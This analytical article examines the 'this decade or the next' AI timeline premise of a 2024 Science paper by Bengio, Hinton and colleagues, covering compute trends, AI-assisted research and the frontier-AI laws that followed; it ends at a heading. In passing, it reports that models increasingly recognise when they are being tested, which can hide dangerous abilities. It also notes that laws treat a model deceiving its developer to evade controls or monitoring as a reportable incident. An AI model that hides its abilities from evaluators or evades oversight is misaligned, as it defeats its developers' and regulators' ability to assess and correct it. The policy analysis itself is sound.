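# The timeline premise of "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (Science, 2024)

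## What the paper said, October 2023 to May 2024

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) is a four-page policy article in *Science* by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors. They describe the dangers they expect from very capable artificial intelligence (AI) and recommend how governments and companies should prepare. The urgency of these recommendations depends a good deal on the timeline premise, which they state in one sentence near the beginning. They say society must take seriously the possibility of generalist AI that outperforms humans across many critical domains within the current decade or the next, which means by about the end of 2039.

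A generalist AI system can do many kinds of cognitive work, unlike a program built for a single task such as chess. Frontier AI means the few most capable AI systems at a given time. The British government used a similar definition in 2023, covering any highly capable general-purpose model that matched or exceeded the best models of the day, according to *UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publishes paper on Emerging Processes*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. Developers produce such a model in a training run, the computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on a large body of data. The training run is usually the largest single computing expense in building a model, which is why arguments about how fast AI will advance so often involve money and chips.

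### Authors and versions

The article grew out of *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and 22 others posted online on 24 October 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, announced it as a "consensus paper" with a separate policy supplement. The release was almost certainly timed for the first AI Safety Summit, which opened eight days later at Bletchley Park in England. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit's purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI.

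Most of the authors are computer scientists, and three of them (Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing) hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The group also included Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won a Nobel prize in economics, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao, who study governance in China. They worked at institutions in Canada, the United States, Britain, China, Israel and Germany, and four of the original 24 were in China. In a comment under the web text of *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, one co-author gave the mix of Western and Chinese academics and "no participation from industry" as reasons for having worked on it.

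The remark about industry needs some qualification. Pieter Abbeel was president and chief scientist of the robotics company Covariant.ai, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The interests the authors declared in 2024 included Jeff Clune's advisory post at Google DeepMind and Hadfield's years as a policy adviser to OpenAI, which ended in 2023. Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind after the group had written the manuscript. Russell described the paper more carefully to TIME, calling it "reasonably free of influence from vested interests".

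The paper was the third prominent statement on AI risk in 2023. In March an open letter had asked AI laboratories to pause training the largest models for six months, and in May hundreds of academics and company heads had signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. Russell told TIME that governments now accepted the risks and were asking what to do about them, and that the paper was an answer. Abbeel had signed neither earlier statement but joined this one because he found its tone cautiously optimistic.

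*Science* published the reworked article, after peer review, on 20 May 2024, the day before a second summit opened in Seoul, and included it in the issue of 24 May. Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher, had joined as the 25th author, and Kahneman had died. In a press release titled *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford said this was the first time that such a large and international group of experts had agreed on priorities for policymakers regarding the risks of advanced AI. By May 2026, Scopus, an index of scholarly literature, listed 232 citations of the article.

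### How the wording changed

In October 2023 the authors wrote that people "must take seriously" the chance that generalist AI "will outperform" humans "across many critical domains", either in the current decade or in the following one. They did not change this sentence when they revised the preprint in November 2023.

In *Science*, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" revised the premise to the possibility that "highly powerful" generalist systems that outperform human abilities across many critical domains "will be developed" in the same period. The University of Oxford used the same construction in its press release. Alongside the premise, the authors also acknowledge that they do not know for certain how the future of AI will unfold.

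The change may have been only tidying, but it alters what would count as the premise coming true. The October sentence is about performance, and a reader could reasonably take it to mean the AI that people generally encounter. The May sentence requires only that the systems exist, so a few systems inside one company's data centre would satisfy it, even if nobody outside the company had ever used them.

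The authors' version of the 2024 article also omits a sentence that appeared in both 2023 texts: "The pace of progress may surprise us again." It refers to sudden breakthroughs and unpredictable progress. The 2023 sentence plainly meant that AI might again advance faster than people expected, because it came just after a description of progress as swift and surprising. The later text is more even-handed on this point, since unpredictable progress can also be slow.

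The body of the article became slightly more guarded, but the abstract, which far more people read, became bolder. The October 2023 abstract mentions "rapid and continuing AI progress" but nobody's forecasts. In the abstract of the *Science* article, Bengio and colleagues write that society's response does not match "the possibility of rapid, transformative progress that is expected by many experts". Saying that many experts expect such progress is a stronger claim than saying it is possible.

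It is hard to tell how closely all 25 authors considered this exact wording. When a reader of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, brought up the listing of Kahneman as an author after his death, someone replying on behalf of Bengio and colleagues said that, as far as they remembered, the other authors had not gone through another round of approval for the final edits either. There is no evidence that those edits changed the premise. Still, being listed as an author is better evidence of agreement with the premise's substance than with the choice between "will outperform" and "will be developed".

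### What the claim commits its authors to

The word "generalist" means that the premise requires breadth within a single system. The authors point out that AI had already surpassed people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold, but a large collection of such specialised programs would not be a generalist system. The premise does not require a body, since the authors describe the companies' goal in terms of cognitive work. It also does not strictly require autonomy, meaning the ability to plan and act without step-by-step human direction, so a system that outperformed experts only when someone asked it a question would meet the wording. Autonomy does matter a great deal to the authors' account of how AI could cause harm, and in the 2024 abstract they describe companies as turning towards generalist systems that act autonomously.

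The authors do not specify a standard for "outperforming human abilities." The comparison could be with an average adult, a working professional or the best living specialist, and AI could reach these levels many years apart. The authors also do not say how reliable the system must be, or whether it must be cheaper or faster than the person. It is therefore unclear whether a system would qualify if it beat a specialist on most attempts but failed absurdly on the rest.

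Bengio and colleagues use the phrase "critical domains" again later in the October text, where they give hacking, social manipulation, deception and strategic planning as examples. These abilities matter because of the damage they could do. If "many critical domains" in the premise has the same sense, a system could fulfil the premise while remaining poor at a good deal of ordinary office work. But Bengio and colleagues never say that the two uses match, or how many domains they mean by "many", so a reader could reasonably take "critical" to mean economically important.

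On any reading, the premise requires less than human-level AI as Bengio had defined it in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), given to a US Senate committee that month, described human-level systems as comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks. The October paper likewise describes the companies' aim as matching or exceeding people in "most cognitive work". The premise's "many critical domains" is a lower bar, and a system could meet it years earlier.

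The date is the most definite part of the claim. Counting decades in the ordinary way, the period runs to the end of 2039, a little over sixteen years after the first version. This is close to what the two lead authors were saying individually. Bengio told the senators that he had once thought human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away, and now thought the plausible range was a few years to a couple of decades. Hinton had made a similar revision that spring. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he used to think machines cleverer than people were as much as 50 years away, and now tentatively said 5 to 20. Both men's ranges extended to about 2043, past the end of the paper's period, but they could sign without difficulty because the sentence says only that the systems might arrive within it.

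The timeline premise also has no probability attached, and people can read such wording very differently. In 1951 the CIA's estimates office judged it a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office, had taken the phrase to mean about 65%, but when he asked the members of the board that produced the estimate, their figures ran from 20% to 80%, according to an account quoted in Collins (2018), *How likely is "likely"?*. Kent later argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* for using a few odds expressions consistently and unambiguously. The 25 authors may have differed as widely as Kent's colleagues did. Leaving out a number let them agree anyway, which is useful in a consensus paper, but it keeps readers from knowing what they believed.

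The paper gives no probability, but its argument does not need a precise one, because "must take seriously" is a claim about what to do. Suppose the systems arrive by 2039 with probability *p*, that preparing in advance would avert a loss *L* if they do, and that preparing costs *C*. Preparation is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, any probability above 1% justifies preparing, whether an author privately thinks it is 20% or 80%. The paper does not include this calculation, but Bengio reasoned in much this way before the Senate, where he granted that there was great uncertainty about the most extreme risks and said that their size made him lean towards prudence. The probability does matter for deciding how much to spend or how heavy a restriction to accept.

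One can therefore reject the premise by arguing either that the chance of such systems by 2039 is negligible or that it is real but too small to justify acting on. If the systems appear before 2040, that will show the possibility was real, but if they do not, the authors can still fairly say it was worth preparing for.

### The argument, step by step

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" begins with how quickly AI had recently improved. In 2019, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten. Four years later, AI systems were writing software and producing photorealistic images on demand. The paper concedes that current systems still lack important capabilities and that "we do not know how long it will take to develop them".

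1. Companies are racing to build generalist systems that match or exceed human abilities in most cognitive work, and are putting more resources and new techniques into the effort.
2. There is room to scale. Technology companies have the cash for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones, and in 2024 the authors added growth rates for spending, chips and algorithms.
3. AI speeds up AI research, because developers already use AI assistants for programming and for collecting data.
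4. There is "no fundamental reason" for progress to slow or halt at the human level. AI has already passed it in narrow fields, and software has advantages over people: it acts faster, absorbs more knowledge, and can run in millions of copies.
5. Society must therefore take seriously the possibility that such systems will exist within this decade or the next.

No date appears before the conclusion. The race explains the motive, the cash and the research assistants bear on speed, and the point about the human level removes a supposed ceiling, but 2039 can't be calculated from any of this. The steps support only the claim that the authors know of nothing that would reliably hold such systems back for sixteen years. The opening concession fits this claim, since nobody can promise that the missing capabilities will take longer than that without knowing how long they will take.

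The lead authors disagreed about what those missing capabilities were. Bengio told the Senate that Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known, but that he and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, believed AI still lacked aspects of cognition related to reasoning. He added that researchers could be close to a breakthrough on these. On Hinton's view, the second step matters most, since a company that has the ingredients mainly needs larger training runs. Bengio's view implies that money alone might not be enough and that the timing depends on a discovery nobody can predict.

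## The evidence behind the claim, then and in 2026

Bengio and colleagues added three growth rates in 2024. Each year, investment in training was tripling, training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient, and chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective. All three rates come from Epoch AI, an organisation that compiles data on AI trends. Epoch also supplied one of the two cost estimates behind the claim that companies could afford training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger, so an error in its data could affect all four numbers.

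### Spending on training

The tripling comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), in which Ben Cottier estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. He divided the computation each run used by the computation a dollar of hardware could buy at the time. Costs grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year, or 0.49 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56 orders of magnitude.

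Most of those systems were small. The fitted line starts at two cents in 2009 and ends at $80,000 in 2022. Among the 25 systems that used unusually large amounts of computing, Cottier found that costs grew by only about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 1.6. He considered these large systems a better guide to the frontier and used their rate to forecast when a single training run would cost 1% of America's GDP. The result was 2040, whereas the faster rate gives 2032. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" is about frontier AI but uses the faster rate. Cottier's caveats give some support to that choice. He warned that the slow rate could not last, because ordinary systems would otherwise soon overtake the largest ones in cost, and that a few very expensive early game-playing programs had flattened the trend.

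The study cited in the article was weak support for the claim that training costs triple each year, but later data show that tripling is a fair description of the frontier. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) examined 41 models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. It found that training costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The rate was about 2.9 without the models that ran on Google's in-house chips, whose costs are harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives 3.5 times a year.

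The cost of the most expensive training run has risen more slowly. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $40 million. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at $490 million, about 12 times as much. In mid-2026, Grok 4 was still the largest run that Epoch AI knew of. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* also finds a roughly tenfold rise between GPT-4 and July 2026. The cost would have risen 18-fold by then if it had grown 2.4 times a year, and nearly 40-fold if it had tripled every year. Companies now disclose little about their runs, so there may well be costlier ones that outsiders don't know about.

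Companies' total computing bills have grown much faster. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals also include experiments and the cost of running models for customers, so they are a poor guide to the size of any one training run.

### Chips and algorithms

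The chip figure is the best supported of the three rates. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos found that price-performance, the computation a chip delivers per dollar, had doubled every 2.1 years for calculations with 32-bit numbers, or grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. AI developers have increasingly moved to shorter, less precise numbers, which chips with dedicated circuits process about eight times faster on average, so the 1.4 omits a large one-off gain. The most cost-effective chip by this measure was a consumer graphics card. Using a measure closer to what AI companies buy, Epoch AI finds growth of 49% a year since 2023. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

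The algorithm figure is much less certain. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) studied 124 programs that recognise what is in a photograph, all tested on a standard image collection called ImageNet. They fitted a statistical model in which accuracy depended on computing, data and the year of publication, using the effect of the year to measure improvements in methods. By their estimate, better methods halved the computing needed for a given accuracy every nine months, which makes algorithms about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Their 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a yearly improvement of between 1.4 and 8 times. Bengio and colleagues gave the central figure without the interval and applied it to AI training in general.

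It was a reasonable guess for language models, as it turned out. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the standard estimate for them as about three times a year between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates disagree wildly:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, arrives at 1.6 times a year with the amount of data and the size of the model held fixed.
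- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, have a central estimate of 6, with a range from 1 to 50.
- Anson Ho's own best guess a few months later, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, was 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He added that it might change with what he had eaten for breakfast.
- The MIRI analysis reaches 16 to 60 for models that catch up with an ability some earlier model already had.

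The gains from better methods are hard to separate from the gains from bigger budgets. Earlier research had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed key innovations from small models one at a time and found that those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others they found in the literature added less than another factor of ten. They traced much of the remainder to methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. In one comparison, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

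"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" lists money and algorithms as two separate reasons to expect progress. If the biggest algorithmic gains appear only in large runs, a slowdown in spending would also slow algorithmic progress. Ho is cautious about the result because the team extrapolated across five orders of magnitude from small experiments. He also thinks better training data may explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress.

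### How long the room for scaling lasts

The claim that companies could afford training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger is based on a comparison in the paper's reference list. At the end of 2022, Google's parent company, Alphabet, held $113.8 billion in cash and short-term securities. Epoch had put GPT-4's training cost at $50 million, and OpenAI's chief executive had said the whole process cost more than $100 million. Alphabet's holdings were about 1,100 to 2,300 times these amounts, so the authors rounded down.

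But these training costs cover only the part of the hardware's value that a run uses up. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. Alphabet's reserves would have paid for a computer about 140 times as expensive. The lower end of the paper's range therefore looks affordable, while the upper end depends on renting hardware, reusing it for years afterwards or borrowing.

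Companies did borrow, and they borrowed far more than the 2022 cash reserves. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies expected to make nearly $700 billion of AI capital investments in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, five of the biggest spenders, including Alphabet, were on course to invest more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of that year. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the same quarter, yet Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026) reports that it plans to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years. The practical limit on spending is how much money investors will supply.

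Even so, cost sets a limit. A machine 1,000 times as expensive as GPT-4's would cost about $800 billion, and Epoch AI puts all AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. Epoch also says that sharply accelerating the production of computing power would require dramatic economic changes.

The room for growth is 100-fold to 1,000-fold, or two to three orders of magnitude. At *g* orders of magnitude a year, using it up takes 2/*g* to 3/*g* years. Tripling every year is 0.477 orders of magnitude a year, which gives 4.2 to 6.3 years. The last column counts from GPT-4's release.

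| Yearly growth in training cost | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times (Epoch AI, November 2026) | 3.7 years | 5.5 years | 2026 to 2028 |
| 3 times (Bengio and colleagues) | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 2027 to 2029 |
| 2.4 times (Cottier and colleagues) | 5.3 years | 7.9 years | 2028 to 2031 |
| 1.6 times (Epoch AI, large systems, 2023) | 10 years | 15 years | 2033 to 2038 |

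At each of these growth rates, a training run costing 1,000 times as much as GPT-4's would happen before the end of 2039. This is decent support for "this decade or the next" as a period in which developers could make very large increases in computing, and which decade depends mostly on the growth rate. As of mid-2026, the most expensive known run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's. If that record grows 2.4 times a year, it would reach 100 times GPT-4's cost in 2029 and 1,000 times in 2031.

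Chips and algorithms add to this. The article's three rates multiply to about 10.5, so each year's largest run would be equivalent to roughly ten of the previous year's. With the slowest spending rate in the table and the low ends of the intervals for chips and algorithms, the product is a little under 3, which would still mean a more than millionfold rise by the end of 2039. This assumes the rates are independent, which Gundlach and colleagues' results put in doubt. On the faster rates, spending would stop being the main source of progress around 2030, and any progress in the remaining nine years would have to come mostly from chips, algorithms and data.

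### AI speeding up AI research

The evidence that AI was already helping to improve AI was thin in 2023. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" cites a Google tool that completed programmers' code, Anthropic's method of training a model partly on feedback from AI instead of people, and a Google program that arranged components on a chip. Other researchers later disputed the chip-layout result. These tools did parts of the work, but that doesn't show that better models arrived sooner because of them.

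The evidence is far stronger now. In October 2026 Infobae reported, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it deserves some caution. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a smaller but clear change at OpenAI, where contributors to the programming tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later.

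How much this speeds up progress is a separate question, because writing code is only one part of research. Experiments also need computing power, and if only large runs can show which new methods are best, a company with unlimited AI researchers would still have to wait for chips. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that dividing work among millions of AI researchers and recombining their results could also slow progress.

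Economists and forecasters often summarise the question in one parameter, the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, each improvement in AI yields enough extra research to produce a still faster improvement, and progress accelerates by itself, while below 1 the feedback fades. Ho reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The timeline premise requires only that AI help somewhat with research, not that progress accelerate by itself. On the 2026 evidence, this step has gained more support than any other in the argument.

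### Whether progress stops at the human level

The authors supported their claim that there is "no fundamental reason" for AI progress to stop at human ability with three cases in which AI had already surpassed it. IBM's Deep Blue did so in chess, another program did so in multiplayer poker, and DeepMind's AlphaFold did so in predicting the shapes of proteins. These cases refute the idea that human ability is a natural limit for machines.

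These examples are weaker evidence about generalist systems. Chess and poker have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play as many games as computing power allows and always learn how it did. Management and diplomacy don't provide that feedback. The AlphaFold comparison is odd because people never worked out protein shapes by thought alone. They used laboratory experiments, and AlphaFold's designers trained it on the results. The examples are also little help in predicting timing, since Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and the poker program didn't follow until 2019.

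A sceptic could add that language models learn largely from human writing and so might level off near the ability of the people who wrote it. The chess and poker programs don't settle this, because they could improve without imitating people. Generalist models could be trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which weakens the objection in those fields. It still has some force in fields where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

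The paper's better argument is about software itself and doesn't depend on games or proteins. If a generalist system became exactly as good as a competent professional and then stopped improving, its speed and the ease of copying it would still let it outperform people in many fields. This holds only if the system reaches professional level, and the phrase "no fundamental reason" still allows for practical obstacles such as shortages of money, electricity or good data.

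### From computing to abilities

Growth in spending, chips and algorithms does not by itself say when a particular ability will arrive. Ho and colleagues come closest to connecting the two. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, and found that the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

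Here *C* is the capability score, *F* is the computation used in training, and *b* rises as methods improve. Their average value of *k* is 0.168, so a thousandfold increase in computation, without better methods, adds about 1.2 points, slightly more than the 1.05-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Scaling by the full amount the authors thought affordable would therefore add about one more gain of that size, before counting better algorithms and cheaper chips.

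That prediction is useful, but no score on the scale corresponds to "outperforms humans across many critical domains". The tests are weighted towards mathematics and reasoning, and are often less realistic than actual work. Someone could correctly forecast a model's score in 2032 and still not know whether the model could run a company or plan a cyberattack without help.

The inputs have also been a poor guide to when jumps would come. From September 2024, companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that its capability index, which uses a similar method, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this feature. Ho observes that abilities improved over the year to February 2026 with little growth in training computation. GPT-5 used less of it than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, but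 scored higher, at 2.65 compared with 2.09. A forecast based only on the size of training runs would have underestimated the pace of progress. Future forecasts of this kind could overestimate it if some missing ability turns out not to respond to scale.

Bengio and colleagues do not cite a forecasting survey to support the abstract's remark about what "many experts" expect. The only poll of experts in their reference list was about safety and governance practices at AI companies.

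## The policies the authors drew from the premise, and what became of them

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors could recommend policies without a forecast because they thought "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". If governments prepare and AI advances slowly, they will have spent some money too early, but the authors fear irreversible harm if AI advances quickly and governments haven't prepared.

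They also expected preparation to take a long time. Some of the safety problems they listed may need research breakthroughs, and they doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to judge advanced systems. The world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and they warned that decades could be too long for AI.

### What the argument depends on

The earlier inequality, *p* × *L* > *C*, treats the avoidable loss and the cost of preparing as single numbers. But early measures may prevent only part of the harm, and some cost far more than others. The following reconstruction, which is not in the paper, separates these factors. As before, *p* is the probability that the systems arrive. Let *H* be the harm they would do to an unprepared society, and *e* the share of that harm that early measures would prevent. Let *B* be the cost of building institutions and doing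 safety research, and *R* the cost of strict rules for developers. Doing all of this now is worthwhile when

*p* × *e* × *H* > *B* + *R*

As an invented example, suppose the harm would be $1,000 billion and early measures would prevent 10% of it, saving $100 billion if the systems arrive. If the measures cost $21 billion ($1 billion for institutions and research and $20 billion for strict rules), acting now makes sense if the probability that the systems arrive is above 21%. If the harm were ten times as large, a probability above 2.1% would be enough. But if the measures prevented only 1% of the original harm, they would save just $10 billion, and acting would be a mistake even if the systems were certain to arrive.

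The authors say most about how large the harm could be, but their case that early measures would work is weaker. They admit that they don't know whether technical work can solve the main safety problems in time. Strict rules could also delay AI's benefits, and the authors themselves expect that AI could help cure diseases and raise living standards.

### Capability triggers and safety cases

The authors wanted policies that governments could adopt "despite disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines". They mainly proposed capability triggers, rules that take effect automatically when AI systems reach a stated level of ability. Strict requirements would apply if AI advanced quickly and relax if progress slowed.

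In the reconstruction above, a trigger means that society pays for institutions and research now but pays for strict rules only if the systems arrive:

*p* × *e* × *H* > *B* + *p* × *R*

With the original numbers, the threshold falls from 21% to 1.25%. Two legislators who put the chance at 5% and 15% should both vote against strict rules today and in favor of the same rules with a trigger, so they don't have to agree on when AI will arrive.

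This works only if someone notices the ability in time. The authors acknowledge that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, because a model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. They therefore recommend large safety margins. A wide margin sets off the trigger earlier and more often, which brings back some of the burden the trigger was meant to avoid. Testing has since become harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

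Safety cases adjust to progress in a similar way. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, in which a developer tries to show that a system's risks are within acceptable limits. Companies already make them in aviation, medical devices and defence software. The developer identifies the hazards, describes the safeguards, and makes claims that others can test. Regulators set the limits, hire experts to check the argument, and hold the developer liable if its claims are false.

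If a system is too weak to do much damage, its developer can argue this and provide test results. The developer of a stronger system has to show instead that its safeguards will hold. The burden therefore grows with the system's abilities, and legislators don't need to list every dangerous ability in advance. The authors put the burden of proof on developers partly because governments lack expertise, but governments need much of the same expertise to judge whether a safety case is good.

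### One-third of research budgets

The authors asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author, said in the University of Oxford press release that this "should be the minimum" and that AI labs spent far less on safety than on making their systems more capable. The authors call one-third "comparable" to funding for capabilities, which is a little loose, because safety would get half as much as capabilities if the other two-thirds all went to capabilities.

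The paper's only figure for the existing balance between safety and other AI research is an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. This can't be compared directly with a share of spending, because a company may spend heavily on safety work and publish none of it, while a university group can write many papers on a small budget.

The proposal was not included in California's SB 53, the first of three state laws on frontier AI. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, from cybersecurity to the use of outside assessors, but spending is not one of them (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's list of subjects is nearly identical.

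A required share would be hard to enforce anyway. The authors' research list includes making AI behave predictably in new situations, which also makes AI easier to sell. A company could therefore meet much of the one-third requirement by relabelling work it was already doing.

Public funding for AI oversight started very low. The University of Oxford pointed out that the US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million in 2024, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had $6.7 billion. The comparison is a bit unfair because the FDA oversees whole industries with products already on sale, but a 670-fold difference is large even allowing for that.

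### Company promises

In an if-then commitment, a company promises to take a stated safety measure if its model shows a stated dangerous ability. For example, it might promise tighter security and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The authors saw these commitments as a stopgap until regulations were complete.

At the Seoul summit, which opened the day after *Science* published the article, 16 AI developers signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. The article is very unlikely to have prompted these commitments, because companies and governments rarely draft agreements like this in a day, and several developers had been publishing such frameworks since 2023.

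In 2025, 12 companies published or updated their frameworks, according to Bengio and colleagues in the 2026 safety report. The promises varied widely in strength. OpenAI and Meta said they would stop developing a model that reached their highest risk level, in OpenAI's case until its safeguards met a stated standard. Amazon promised only that it would not release a model publicly without suitable safeguards, and Nvidia required a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee.

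Some of the commitments changed how companies behaved. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Companies report too few incidents for outsiders to judge how much safer this made anyone.

Promising to stop puts a company at a greater disadvantage than promising to add safeguards, because competitors can use the time to get ahead. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, that is, whether or not its rivals did the same. The Next Web noted the change that November in an article about a public statement criticising the company.

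The authors had warned that without enforceable rules, companies might cut corners on safety to gain a competitive edge. Stuart Russell said in the Oxford press release that the paper called for strict regulation, "not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

### From promises to legal duties

The European Union and three American states have since made parts of these voluntary practices into law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to help comply with the AI Act, which is binding. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta.

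California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York terms in the table come from the amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

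| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
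| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

All three laws therefore apply on the basis of computing power and revenue, not a model's abilities. A large developer covered by them must define and publish its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and follow its own framework. This gives if-then commitments some legal force, but the company still chooses both the condition and the response. In California, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could withdraw a promise to pause as long as it explained why.

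The closest thing to a capability trigger in these laws is part of the definition of a critical safety incident. A developer must report to a state office if its model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The incident does not cause stricter rules to take effect.

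The computing power used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its ability. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the frontier by then. If training methods become 2.5 times more efficient each year, as the authors assumed, then in five years a developer could match the performance of a 10²⁶-operation model with about 10²⁴ operations. The laws would not apply to that new model, even though they cover equally capable models today.

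Legislators still had practical reasons for using computing power. A developer can estimate it before training begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and to favour definitions that outsiders can verify. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that computing power and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves. They add that when a rule requires only documentation, applying it to the wrong company does little damage.

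The 25 authors had asked for considerably more. They wanted outside auditors to have access to a model's inner workings from the start of development, and they warned governments not to rely only on reports of companies' own evaluations shortly before release. The state laws mostly go no further than that, since a developer has to publish only summaries of its own risk assessments when it releases a model. The Illinois audits will be useful for checking whether a company complies with the framework requirements, but that does not amount to examining the model.

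The laws are stronger on AI that companies do not release. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This fits the 2024 wording of the timeline premise, which counts a system even if nobody outside the company uses it.

These laws came from sources other than the *Science* article. California's legislature credited the recommendations of a state working group and noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. New York and Illinois then drew on California's law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

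The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no record yet of how well they work. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced an AI unit to enforce the state's law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Licensing and halting

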